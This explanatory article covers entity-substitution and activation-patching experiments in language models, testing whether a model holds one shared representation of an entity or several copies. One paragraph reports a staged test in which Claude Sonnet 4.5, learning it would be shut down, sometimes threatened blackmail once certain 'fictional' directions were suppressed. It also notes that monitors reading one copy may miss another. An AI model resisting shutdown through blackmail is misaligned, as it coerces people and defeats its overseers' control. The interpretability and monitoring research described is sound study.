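# Entity Substitution Experiments: Shared or Duplicated Representations in Language Models

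## What entity substitution is and what it is used to show

Entity substitution is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher keeps the prompt the same but replaces a language model's internal representation of one entity, such as a country, with that of another, then checks how the model's answer changes.

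In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic's Claude models, took three prompts about France: "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They then replaced France with China in the model's internal representations, making the same change in all three prompts, at every position in the text and across a band of middle layers. The answers changed from Paris, French and Europe to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, although the text still mentioned only France.

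*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds a fourth question, about currency, whose answer the edit changed to Yuan. It argues that if each kind of question had relied on its own copy of the country, the edit could have changed at most one answer. Because all four changed, it concludes that all four computations must read the same representation.

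That conclusion holds only if the edit changed a single copy. An edit that writes at every position and in many layers could have changed several copies, and the answers would still have changed together. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model keeps a shared variable, meaning one representation of the country that many computations read, or separate copies, each used to answer a different question. Telling these apart requires knowing where a model could keep a copy.

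### Where a model can hold an entity

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's numbered place in the text is its token position. The model looks up a starting vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the end of the prompt into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring token is its top prediction for the next token.

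A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" in "the capital of France is" can take in something from the vector at "France". It consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different positions. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the whole process as a running sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, it comes to this:

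state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the blocks only add, whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A representation of France at layer 10 could therefore serve computations at layers 12, 20 and 30. This makes a shared variable plausible, but the same architecture also allows copies. Attention can copy information about the country from its own position to the next word and on to the end of the prompt, and a single long vector can represent the country along more than one direction. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not rule out other representations of refusal in the model.

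Word order matters too, because a mask in these models stops each token from attending to later ones, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. The state at "France" can therefore reflect the word "capital" in "the capital of France is", but it cannot reflect the word "continent" in "France is on the continent of".

The state at "France" also soon holds more than the country's identity. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the usual account of factual recall, in which early MLP blocks load facts about an entity onto the last token of its name, and attention from the end of the prompt then fetches the one the question needs. A researcher who copies a middle-layer state of "China" may therefore also copy "Beijing".

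### Activation patching

The standard way to substitute an entity is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention: the researcher overwrites part of the model's internal state in one run with the state recorded in another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps. For a country they look like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the entity. "The capital of China is" will be the donor prompt and "The capital of France is" the receiving prompt. (Papers call them source and destination, or source and base, and do not agree on which is which.)
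2. Run the model on the donor prompt and record the residual stream at "China" after a chosen layer, say layer 15.
3. Run the model on the receiving prompt, and when the computation has finished layer 15, overwrite the vector at "France" with the recorded one.
4. Let the run continue. All later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Score the answer, then repeat for other layers and positions.

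In step 4, the other positions keep whatever information they took from "France" during the first fifteen layers. If the model has already copied the country to the end of the prompt, the patch does not change that copy. The result can therefore depend on which layer and position are patched. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) found that patching the entity's own token transfers the entity in early and middle layers but rarely in late ones, where patching the final token works instead. A patch may fail at one position only because the information has already moved to another.

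When two names have different numbers of tokens, *Context Is King* (2026) aligns them at their last tokens and overwrites as many positions as the shorter name has.

The donor prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A patch from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. A patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that handle the language of the prompt. Neither patch detects what its two prompts have in common, such as the fact that both call for a place name. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) regard this dependence on the donor prompt as a weakness. They studied a task in which a small model, GPT-2, must complete a date range with a later year. Different attention heads appeared to matter depending on whether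 the starting year in the contrasting prompt ended in 01 or 00.

A successful substitution also shows two separate things: the patched state was sufficient to bring in "Beijing", and nothing outside the patch was strong enough to keep "Paris" as the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the old answer can survive a patch. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, overwriting only one changes nothing. A researcher who patches them one at a time may then conclude that neither matters.

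### Scoring a patched run

The simplest way to score a patch is to check whether "Beijing" became the model's first choice, as Gurnee and colleagues did. This measure is coarse, because a patch can close most of the gap between "Beijing" and the original answer without changing the first choice, and a patch with a small effect can change the first choice if the two cities were nearly tied.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Beijing" minus the logit of "Paris". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Contributions from different parts of the model roughly add up in logits but not in probabilities, where the same increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

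To compare results across prompts, researchers often turn the difference into a share of the full effect. The formula in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, amounts to

R = (P − B) / (D − B)

where B is the difference in the unpatched receiving run, D the difference in the donor run and P the difference in the patched run. R is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it produced the donor's full preference. The chart study applied this to complete answers, adding up the log probability of each token given the ones before it, so that the first piece of a long number did not stand for the whole.

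Suppose Beijing trails Paris by 6 logits in the France run and leads by 4 in the China run. A patched run that puts Beijing ahead by 1 scores 7/10. One that leaves it behind by 1 scores 5/10, although the top answer is still Paris. If the patch only damages the computation and leaves the two cities' logits equal, the score is 6/10, even though no information about China was transferred. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the score of each answer separately. Damage is a poor explanation of the France example, since it would not produce the specific answers Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

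### Probing, ablating and steering

Three other techniques turn up throughout this literature, and each supports a different kind of claim.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the continent, from recorded internal states without changing them. If the probe succeeds, the states contain the information, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself from other cues.

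In ablation, the researcher sets part of the model's state to zero, replaces it with its average over many inputs, or subtracts its component along one direction, then checks whether the output gets worse. This is blunter than patching, since zeroing the state at "France" would remove not only the country but also the information that the word is a noun in an English sentence. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model wasn't using the removed information, because another copy may have been enough to produce the answer. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating the direction that a probe has found does not remove what the probe read, so the size of the resulting damage cannot show whether the model needed the information. The paper proposes first training a new probe on the ablated states to check whether the property is still there.

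In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a concept direction to the model's state, leaving the old content in place. A concept direction is a direction in the residual stream whose strength tracks one concept. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

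Unlike all of these, patching inserts a state that the model produced on a real prompt. It changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, and Heimersheim and Nanda add that it tends to keep the model closer to its normal range of states than ablation does.

The France-to-China swap is a hybrid. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far each state pointed along a direction for "France" and a direction for "China", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The swap needs no donor prompt and is much narrower than a whole-state patch, so any information about France outside those two directions remains.

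### Why the difference matters

Developers sometimes want to correct one fact in a trained model without retraining it. If the model stores the fact in one place, a single change should correct its answers to every question that depends on that fact. If it stores separate copies, the edited model could name a country's new capital when asked directly but still place the country's parliament in the old one. Evaluations of edited models therefore test paraphrases and related facts, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*.

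Hochman and colleagues found another reason for caution when editing facts in a model. They ran prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" through LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to find which layers had to process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German". In the layers they were trying to skip, they substituted states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model often still answered correctly when only a few layers processed Merkel's name, and for most facts at least one other set of layers also worked. Having several ways to look up a fact is different from having several copies of Merkel, but it poses a similar problem for editing, because changing one route can leave another intact. Hochman and colleagues think the need for several processing steps may explain why earlier work found that the places where a fact seems to be stored are often not the best places to edit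 it.

Duplicated representations would also be a problem for monitoring, because a monitor that reads one copy could miss a different copy that drives the output. Anthropic used concept directions like those in the France swap to read what a model was representing but not writing. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related directions, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it otherwise never did in this scenario. In this case, the representations they could read did affect behaviour.

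Chen and colleagues point out that a changed answer alone is not enough to tell how much of the receiving question's normal response the intervention has reproduced. For comparison, they replace the name in the receiving question's own text. In one example, they replace SLIB, a piece of software, with another, JDeveloper, and measure how the model's preference shifts between "Oracle Corporation", JDeveloper's developer, and "Java", its programming language. They then take the internal change recorded in other questions when the same replacement is made, add it to the question under test, and see how closely the resulting shift matches the first. If the model used one shared variable in the same way for every question, the shifts should match closely whichever question supplied the change.

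## What follows when many answers change together

At least five internal structures would make every answer change when a researcher replaces France with China. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing affects the next.

- Shared variable: name → one representation of the country → capital readout, language readout and continent readout.
- Separate copies: name → copy 1 → capital readout; name → copy 2 → language readout; name → copy 3 → continent readout.
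- Backup copies: name → copies 1, 2 and 3 → capital readout. The same three copies may also feed the other readouts.
- Stored attributes: name → lookup → Beijing, Chinese and Asia, side by side → each readout fetches the one it needs.
- Loose association: name → a general push towards anything Chinese → higher scores for Beijing, Shanghai, Chinese, Asia and yuan alike.

If the intervention adds only a loose association with China, the model outputs "Beijing" without looking up China's capital. The prompt makes a city likely, the intervention makes words related to China more likely, and "Beijing" best fits both.

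A real model can mix these structures. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained small transformers from units designed to be easy to interpret. The baseline version had both many copies and many readers: changing one concept meant editing a median of 562 units that fired together, and about 21 later units on average read each concept. Oskin then added a training penalty on units whose activity was correlated. After that, a single unit carried the concept and 1.4 later units read it on average, yet the two versions predicted text about equally well (23.2% and 23.9% accuracy on one benchmark). Oskin's units are unusual and the concepts were not countries. Still, if models wired so differently perform alike, researchers cannot tell from accuracy which structure a model uses and have to intervene to find out.

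### A toy model of copies

Suppose a model holds three copies of the country and a researcher can patch each one separately. Let c_i be +1 if copy i holds the new entity (China) and −1 if it holds the old one (France). The score of question r is

L_r = Σ_i w_ri c_i

where w_ri is the weight that question r gives to copy i. Each question's weights add up to 1. A positive score means that the new entity's answer leads, and a negative score means that the old one's does. Before any patch, every score is −1. After a patch to some of the copies, the formula becomes

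L_r = 2 × (total weight of the patched copies) − 1

so an answer changes when the patched copies carry more than half of that question's weight.

With separate copies, copy 1 has all the weight for the capital question, copy 2 for the language question and copy 3 for the continent question. Patching copy 1 moves the capital score to +1 and leaves the other two at −1, so only the capital answer changes. With a shared variable, a single copy has full weight for every question, so patching it changes all three answers.

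If three backup copies each have a weight of 1/3, patching one gives (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 on every question, and no answer changes. Patching two gives +1/3 and patching three gives +1, and in both cases all the answers change. The contribution of a single copy therefore can't be seen from the top answer, but it can be measured on the 0-to-1 scale for partial effects, where patching one, two and three copies scores 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

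Unequal weights can also mislead by making the heaviest copy look like the model's only representation of the country. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, patching the heaviest copy alone gives +0.2 and changes every answer, while patching both of the others gives −0.2 and changes none, even though those two carry 40% of the weight.

### Why patching everything settles nothing

If the researcher patches all three copies, every c_i is +1 and L_r is the sum of the weights, which is 1 for every question. The structures differ only in their weights, so L_r is the same for all of them.

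Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a matching result for real transformers in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They call a set of internal states a complete cut if the output depends on the prompt only through those states. The states at all positions of one layer form a complete cut if the two prompts have the same length and their tokens line up. The last layer's state at the final position is also a complete cut. When a researcher overwrites a complete cut with the states from the donor run, the rest of the model receives exactly what it received in that run, so it produces the donor's output. The patch therefore has the same effect as changing the words of the prompt, however many copies of the country the model has.

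Patching before any copies form is just as uninformative. If a researcher replaces the starting vector for "France" with the one for "China", the model then builds whatever copies it normally builds, and all of them represent China.

Patching only part of a layer can tell researchers more. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, completes a movie review whose positive and negative versions differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, roughly as the toy model predicts for two copies of equal weight. But the toy model's simple sum is only an approximation. In Pythia-410m, another model, patching both words at layer 14 or 15 had about 120% of the effect of changing the whole prompt. A partial patch mixes states from two runs, and the mixture can push the answer further than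 the donor prompt itself does.

Gurnee and colleagues' France-to-China swap could have failed, because it changed only two directions in each state and so did not overwrite a complete cut. Its success suggests that any copies along other directions were too weak to keep Paris as the top answer. It does not show how many copies lay along the two changed directions.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small, readable algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. It gives researchers a formal way to test a hypothesis such as "the model uses one shared variable". In the version in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the researcher writes down the algorithm, assigns a set of the network's internal parts to each of its variables, and leaves out the rest. The researcher then makes the same swap in one of the algorithm's variables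 and in the matching parts of the network, and checks whether the outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues' worked example uses four shapes in two pairs. The correct output is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons encode the result for the first pair and four others encode the result for the second.

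In the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is False. In the donor input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. Replacing the original input's first verdict with the donor's makes both verdicts "no match", so the algorithm's output becomes True, and so does the network's. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 ways to combine a receiving input with a donor, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to take the two verdicts from separate donors. The network's output was the same as the algorithm's every time.

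A trained network will rarely match the algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short, is the share of swaps on which the two give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how well the algorithm approximates the network.

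In the country example, the algorithm would store the country in a single variable and use it to answer every question. A score of 100% does not prove that the model has a shared variable, because the theory allows a researcher to assign several parts of the network to one variable, an operation that Geiger and colleagues call variable merge. If the researcher assigns three separate copies to the variable "country", every swap replaces all three at once, and the network matches the one-variable algorithm perfectly. The algorithm is correct at that level of description, but it leaves out how many copies there are.

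More swaps of the same kind would not help, because all three copies hold the same country on any ordinary prompt. A single donor therefore cannot supply China for copy 1 and Japan for copy 2. Geiger and colleagues also define swaps that take different parts from different donors, as in the shapes example. To use them here, the researcher has to give each suspected copy its own variable. The hypothesis of separate copies, unlike that of a shared variable, then predicts that swapping copy 1 alone will give the answers Beijing, French and Europe.

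Scores between the extremes are harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether "(A and B) or C" is true. One location in the model tracked only C, but when they tested the hypothesis that it held the final answer, the interchange accuracy was still about 78%. Whenever "A and B" is false, the final answer is the same as C, so those inputs can't distinguish a representation of C from a representation of the answer. Similarly, if a set of country questions were so narrow that every answer depended only on the continent, the test couldn't distinguish a representation of the continent from a representation of the country.

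### Average success and joint success

Interchange accuracy and most success rates for edits are averages. To show whether answers change together, a study needs to report joint success, which is how often a single edit changes all of them.

Suppose an edit changes each of four answers 40% of the time. If the successes are independent, all four answers change in 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of cases. If the edit always changes either all four or none, all four change in 40% of cases. The average success rate is 40% either way. The gap is much smaller when success rates are high. At 95% per answer, all four change in 81% of cases if the successes are independent, and in 95% if the answers always change together. A near-perfect average is therefore weak evidence about whether the answers depend on one another.

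Answers that change together don't prove a shared variable either, because some pairs of countries may simply be easier to swap. Suppose the edit never works for half of the pairs, and for the other half it changes each answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. The average is again 40%, but all four answers change in 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 20% of cases. That is eight times the rate expected if every answer had an independent 40% chance of changing, even though the answers are independent within each pair. A researcher can check for this by repeating the edit on the same pair with several wordings and seeing whether the answers still change together.

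An average can also hide differences between groups of entities. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the part of Llama 3.1 8B's state that holds a city's language, using RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities. Overall interchange accuracy was only 14.3%. When they grouped the cities by which swaps succeeded, accuracy was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a Spanish-speaking group. Swaps within these groups shouldn't change the language, so an edit that did nothing would also score well. The swaps that should have changed the language mostly failed.

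### Tests that separate the structures

A token's state depends only on the text up to and including that token, so a researcher can make the same patch under different questions by putting the name first. For example, the states at "France" are identical in "France: the capital is" and "France: the main language is".

The simplest test is to patch one site at a time and ask the model every question after each patch. If patching one site changes only the answer about the capital and patching another changes only the answer about the language, the model has either separate copies or stored attributes. If patching one site changes every answer, that site may be a shared variable or the source of later copies. If patching any single site changes no answers but patching all of them together does, backup copies are a likely explanation.

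Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such redundancy to two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, either of which would have broken it. Only a search over combinations of sites is sure to find every such cause, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three sites to more than a billion for 30. Mueller suggests building up a set of sites step by step, and testing the effects of inserting content as well as removing it.

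Mueller adds that the effects of causes in neural networks usually add up, so each cause makes a measurable difference, as the copies in the toy model do. But if the copies were fully redundant, Beijing would get its full score as soon as one copy held China, and Paris would keep its full score as long as one copy held France. Patching one of three copies would then produce a tie, patching a second would change nothing, and patching the third would put Beijing ahead. Scoring the two cities separately would make the pattern clear, because Beijing's score would rise with the first patch and Paris's would fall only with the last.

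Heimersheim and Nanda call this structure an OR gate, because either input is enough. Inserting the right content at one input produces the behaviour, but removing it from only one input does not stop it. An AND gate needs both inputs, so removing the content from one stops the behaviour, and inserting it at only one does not restore it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to sort the connections inside a model. Connections that only insertion finds belong to OR gates, those that only removal finds belong to AND gates, and those that both find make additive contributions. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function. A country swap inserts China and removes France at once, so a researcher can run both tests in the same run by tracking both answers.

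Patching several sites together can reveal contributions too small to see individually. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), layer 18 showed no visible effect when the researchers patched single positions, but it stood out when they patched all 34 together. They suggest that small contributions from several positions had added up. But a strong group effect does not mean that the members are interchangeable. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* patched two or four neighbouring layers jointly, and it treats a larger effect as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer does the same job.

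Copies may also lie along different directions within a single vector. Patching the whole vector would then replace all of them, so the researcher has to patch individual directions. Some methods for finding these directions return ones with misleadingly large effects.

#### Clamping the other copies

Suppose patching the state at "France" in layer 10 changes every answer. That state could be a shared variable or the source of separate copies that form by layer 15. To find out which, the researcher patches layer 10 while clamping the suspected language copy at its France value. If the capital changes to Beijing but the language stays French, the language readout depends on that copy. If the language changes to Chinese, the readout has another source. Clamping also prevents the clamped parts from compensating for the patch, as some attention heads do when researchers disable others.

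With backup copies, clamping has a partial effect. If the patch reaches two of three equally weighted copies and the researcher clamps the third, every score ends at +1/3. The answers all change, but by a smaller margin than without the clamp.

A researcher can also clamp too many states. If the clamped states block every path from the patch to the output, the model gives its old answers whether its representations are shared or duplicated.

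Path patching is a related test in which the researcher lets a patch affect only one chosen component, while the others still receive the old state. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to determine whether component A affects the output only through B, or affects it directly while B merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases. Sending China from a single site to one readout at a time would show which readouts use that site directly.

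#### Putting different entities in different copies

A more demanding test is to put China in copy 1 and Japan in copy 2, and leave France in copy 3. If the model has separate copies, it should answer Beijing to the capital question, Japanese to the language question and Europe to the continent question. Neither general damage nor a push towards one country would easily explain these answers.

To cover several countries, the toy model must score each one separately, by the total weight of the copies that hold it. If three equally weighted backup copies hold China, Japan and France respectively, each country scores 1/3 on every question. If two copies hold China and one holds Japan, China leads 2/3 to 1/3 on every question. With a true shared variable, only one of the suspected sites matters, and every answer follows the country in that site.

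#### Patching before and after copies could form

Patching the same position at successive layers can show when copies form. An early patch at the name should change every answer under all five structures. If a patch at a later layer no longer changes the capital but still changes the language, the capital readout occurred at an earlier layer. But two readouts can use one shared variable at different layers, so a difference in timing does not prove that there are separate copies. The researcher also needs to find a later site that controls one answer and not the other.

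*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) applies this reasoning to short stories about family relationships. The researchers changed one relationship in a story and tried to restore the original answer by patching. If patching the changed word still restores the answer at a late layer, either the word's information has not yet moved to other positions or the final position reads it directly from there. If patching the final position restores the answer before the last layer, that position already contains all the information about the word needed for the answer.

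A patch at a later site can fail because it is applied at too early a layer. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a model chose between options that each had a name and a description, and swapping the names misled it. The researchers tried to repair the choice by restoring the original states at certain marker tokens. Before layer 13, this recovered less than 5% of the lost preference for the correct description. It recovered more than 90% by layer 16 on one set of tasks and by layer 19 on another. The early repairs failed because the markers picked up information from the misleading names again between layers 13 and 16. Similarly, in a country swap, a researcher who patches a copy before it has finished forming may wrongly conclude that no readout uses it.

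The table shows what each structure predicts, assuming three suspected copies, equal weights for the backup copies, and no interference between patches. "Source" means the state at the name before the copies form.

| Structure | Patch everything, or the source | Patch copy 1 only | Patch the source and clamp copy 2 | China in copy 1, Japan in copy 2, France in copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variable | All answers change | All change if copy 1 is the real site; otherwise none do | All change, unless copy 2 is the real site | Every answer follows the country in the real site |
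| Separate copies | All answers change | Only the capital changes | All change except the language | Beijing, Japanese, Europe |
| Backup copies | All answers change | None change, but every score moves a third of the way | All change, but every score moves only two thirds of the way | The three countries tie on every question |
| Stored attributes | All answers change | Only the capital changes | All change except the language | Beijing, Japanese, Europe |
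| Loose association | All answers change | All scores shift towards China if copy 1 carries the push | All scores still shift towards China if another copy carries the push | Words linked to each country rise on every question, wherever its copy carries the push |

None of the tests can distinguish separate copies from stored attributes, because they show which site controls an answer but not what the site contains. One way to find out is to replace the language copy with the China state from the capital copy. If the model then answers "Chinese", the state must have contained more than the word "Beijing". A failure would be harder to interpret, because the two copies might represent the same country in different formats.

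A loose association can look like a shared variable in the table, so telling them apart requires questions where the associated answer differs from the correct one. Australia is a better donor than China for this purpose because Sydney is better known than the capital, Canberra. A general push towards Australian words should favour Sydney, while a working readout of the country's capital should produce Canberra.

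Chen and colleagues, who studied the replacement of SLIB with JDeveloper, separate the two possibilities with arithmetic. Applied to countries, their method measures how far "Beijing" gains on "Chinese" in the capital question (call this a) and how far "Chinese" gains on "Beijing" in the language question (b). Then

part specific to each question = (a + b)/2

part common to both questions = (a − b)/2

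Suppose a patch raises the logit for Beijing by 4 relative to Chinese on both questions. Then a is +4 and b is −4, so the specific part is 0 and the common part is 4, as expected from a loose association. If the patch instead shifts the logits by 4 towards the correct answer to each question, the specific part is 4 and the common part is 0. The model is then using the new country to answer the question, although it could do so through a shared variable, separate copies or stored attributes.

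## Replacing the whole state of a named entity

The France-to-China swap changed only two directions in each state. A less selective experiment replaces the entire vector at a position with the vector from the donor run. Researchers have done this mainly at the tokens of the entity's name and at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

### When the entity reaches the final token

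*Relation Before Entity* compared the two places in four models with 28 to 36 layers. It used 83 pairs of prompts from eight families: capitals, languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. An "entity" could be a country, a verb such as "walk" or an element such as gold. Each pair contained the same question about two different entities, such as the capital of France and the capital of Japan. In this example, a patch succeeded if the answer changed from Paris to Tokyo.

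In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token succeeded in 90–100% of cases, and patching the final token in about 2.4%. In late layers, patching the final token succeeded in 88–97% of cases, and patching the entity's token in 2–4%. The switch happened at about layer 18–20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20–22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, 24–26 of 32 in Phi-2, and 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Patching the final token fails in early layers because that position does not yet hold the information that ties the answer to a particular entity, and later layers can still copy it from the unpatched "France". Patching the entity's token fails in late layers because the final token already has the information. Attention must therefore carry the decisive information from the entity's token to the final token around the switch layer.

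Before the switch, the final token already encodes which attribute the prompt asks for. In one control, the donor prompt asked for the language of Japan and the receiving prompt asked for the capital of France. At the best layer for each model, patching the final token made the model answer "French" in 79–86% of cases and "Japanese" in at most 11%. The patch transferred the request for a language, and the later layers applied it to France.

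In small models the early final-token state can be even less specific. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) studied Pythia models that had learned facts about countries from plain statements but mostly could not produce them when the prompt was formatted as a list. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, copying in the final-token state from a plain statement fixed this more than 98% of the time at every layer from 0 to 6. It worked even when the donor was "The weather today is", which names no country, but never with a random vector of the same length.

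Late final-token patches have a different weakness, which is that the final token probably already holds a finished answer. In *Relation Before Entity*, even unrelated donor prompts could overwrite the answer in 92–97% of cases near the end of the network. Moving an answer such as "Tokyo" from one run to another at that point reveals little about how the model represents Japan.

### Input, function and return value

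*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) treats factual recall as a function call. The subject (France) is the input, the relation (capital of) is the function, and the object (Paris) is the value it returns. Wang and Xu tested this on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using a database of 26 kinds of fact and keeping only the facts the models already got right.

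To find the states that play each role, they added noise to the starting vectors of the subject, the relation or both, then restored one clean state at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. The subject states that mattered were at the subject's tokens in layers 0–14, the relation states at the relation's tokens in layers 0–10, and the object states at the final token in layers 15–31.

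The researchers then exchanged these states between prompts in four ways. The table illustrates each condition with the receiving prompt "The capital of France is" and the donor prompt "The language of China is". Agreement is how often the patched model's first answer token matched the one the model gave when they changed the text instead. The ranges cover six kinds of fact and two wordings.

| Condition | States taken from the donor | Expected answer | Agreement with changing the text |
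|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | Country | Beijing | 92.4–97.3% |
| Relation only | Relation | French | 92.3–94.9% |
| Object only | Final token | Chinese | 99.1–100% |
| Dual | Country and relation | Chinese | 88.5–92.7% |

The object-only condition is the least surprising because it moves the answer after the model has found it. The dual condition tests whether the subject and relation still work when both come from elsewhere. For capitals in the wording above, the subject patch agreed 97.1% of the time and the relation patch 93.6%. If the two patches failed independently, the dual patch would agree 0.971 × 0.936 = 90.9% of the time, close to the measured 91.1%.

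The subject-only condition matters most for whether representations are duplicated, because its donor prompt involves a different relation. The model computed the state at "China" after reading "language", yet that state still led to the answer "Beijing". This counts against the idea that the model prepares only the representation of China needed for the current question.

The result supports this conclusion only in the wording that puts the relation first. In the other wording, as in "Given China, its language is", the relation comes after the subject, so the state at "China" is the same whichever relation the donor asks about. Agreement was 95.3–97.3% with the subject first and 92.4–97.1% with the relation first, so an earlier relation seems to change the subject's state only slightly, if at all.

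### Moving a concept between languages

Translation is a harder test, because the donor and receiving prompts can differ in the concept, the input language and the output language at once. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five worked examples and one word to translate. In a typical pair, the model had to translate "book" from German to Italian in the donor prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the receiving prompt.

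They first patched the final token, one layer at a time. When they patched any layer up to 11, the model gave the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12 to about 16 it tended to give the Italian word for lemon, and after that the Italian word for book. The output language reached the final token before the concept did, much as the question arrives before the entity in factual recall. The middle stage, with the Italian word for lemon, was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the arrival of the language and the concept seem to overlap more.

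Next they patched the last token of the word to be translated. The concept appeared to build up there over several layers, so they overwrote the token's state at a chosen layer and every later one. When the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for book. It could therefore use a state recorded during a German-to-Italian translation in a French-to-Chinese one.

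#### Why averaging tests for a common code

That success has two possible explanations. The model may represent "book" the same way in every language. Or it may represent "book" differently in each language and have a separate translation routine for each representation, so that it applies the German routine to a German state. To test which explanation is right, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from five prompts with different language pairs and inserted the average.

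If a state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_i, the average over k prompts is

average state = z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_i

Averaging keeps the concept part at full strength, because it is the same in every prompt, and blends the language parts. If the concept had no common part, the average would be a mixture of five codes, each at a fifth of its usual strength, and none of them would be the code for French, the input language of the receiving prompt. A routine built for one language pair should work poorly on such a mixture.

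The average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word more than a single donor did. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples brought no such gain, so the benefit did not come merely from having more samples. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging across languages works like a majority vote, correcting for languages in which the model maps a word poorly onto its concept. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. In a further test, models defined the concept from an averaged state about as well as from the word itself, or better.

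The argument depends on how the later layers respond to weak signals. Suppose the model had five codes with five readers, and the readers' outputs added up. Each reader would receive a fifth of its usual input, and the five small outputs would still sum to a full one. The test rules out this arrangement only if a reader given a weakened code produces much less than a proportional share of its normal output.

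An averaged state can also score well for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They replaced the state at the final token of the failing run with one from a successful run. As controls, they used states from runs that translated a different sentence, and an average of states over many sentences.

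When the successful runs translated into English, patching at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. The score for overlap with the correct English translation rose from its unpatched level by 28.5 points whether the donor had the same sentence or a different one, and by 31.8 points for the average. A matching donor did better than one with a different sentence only from layer 17 onward. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy with a matching donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a donor from another question stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing.

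In the translation test, the average overtook the matching donor again in later layers, so a better score after averaging need not reflect a clearer concept. The result of Dumas and colleagues still stands, since an average without the concept could not produce the Chinese word for book.

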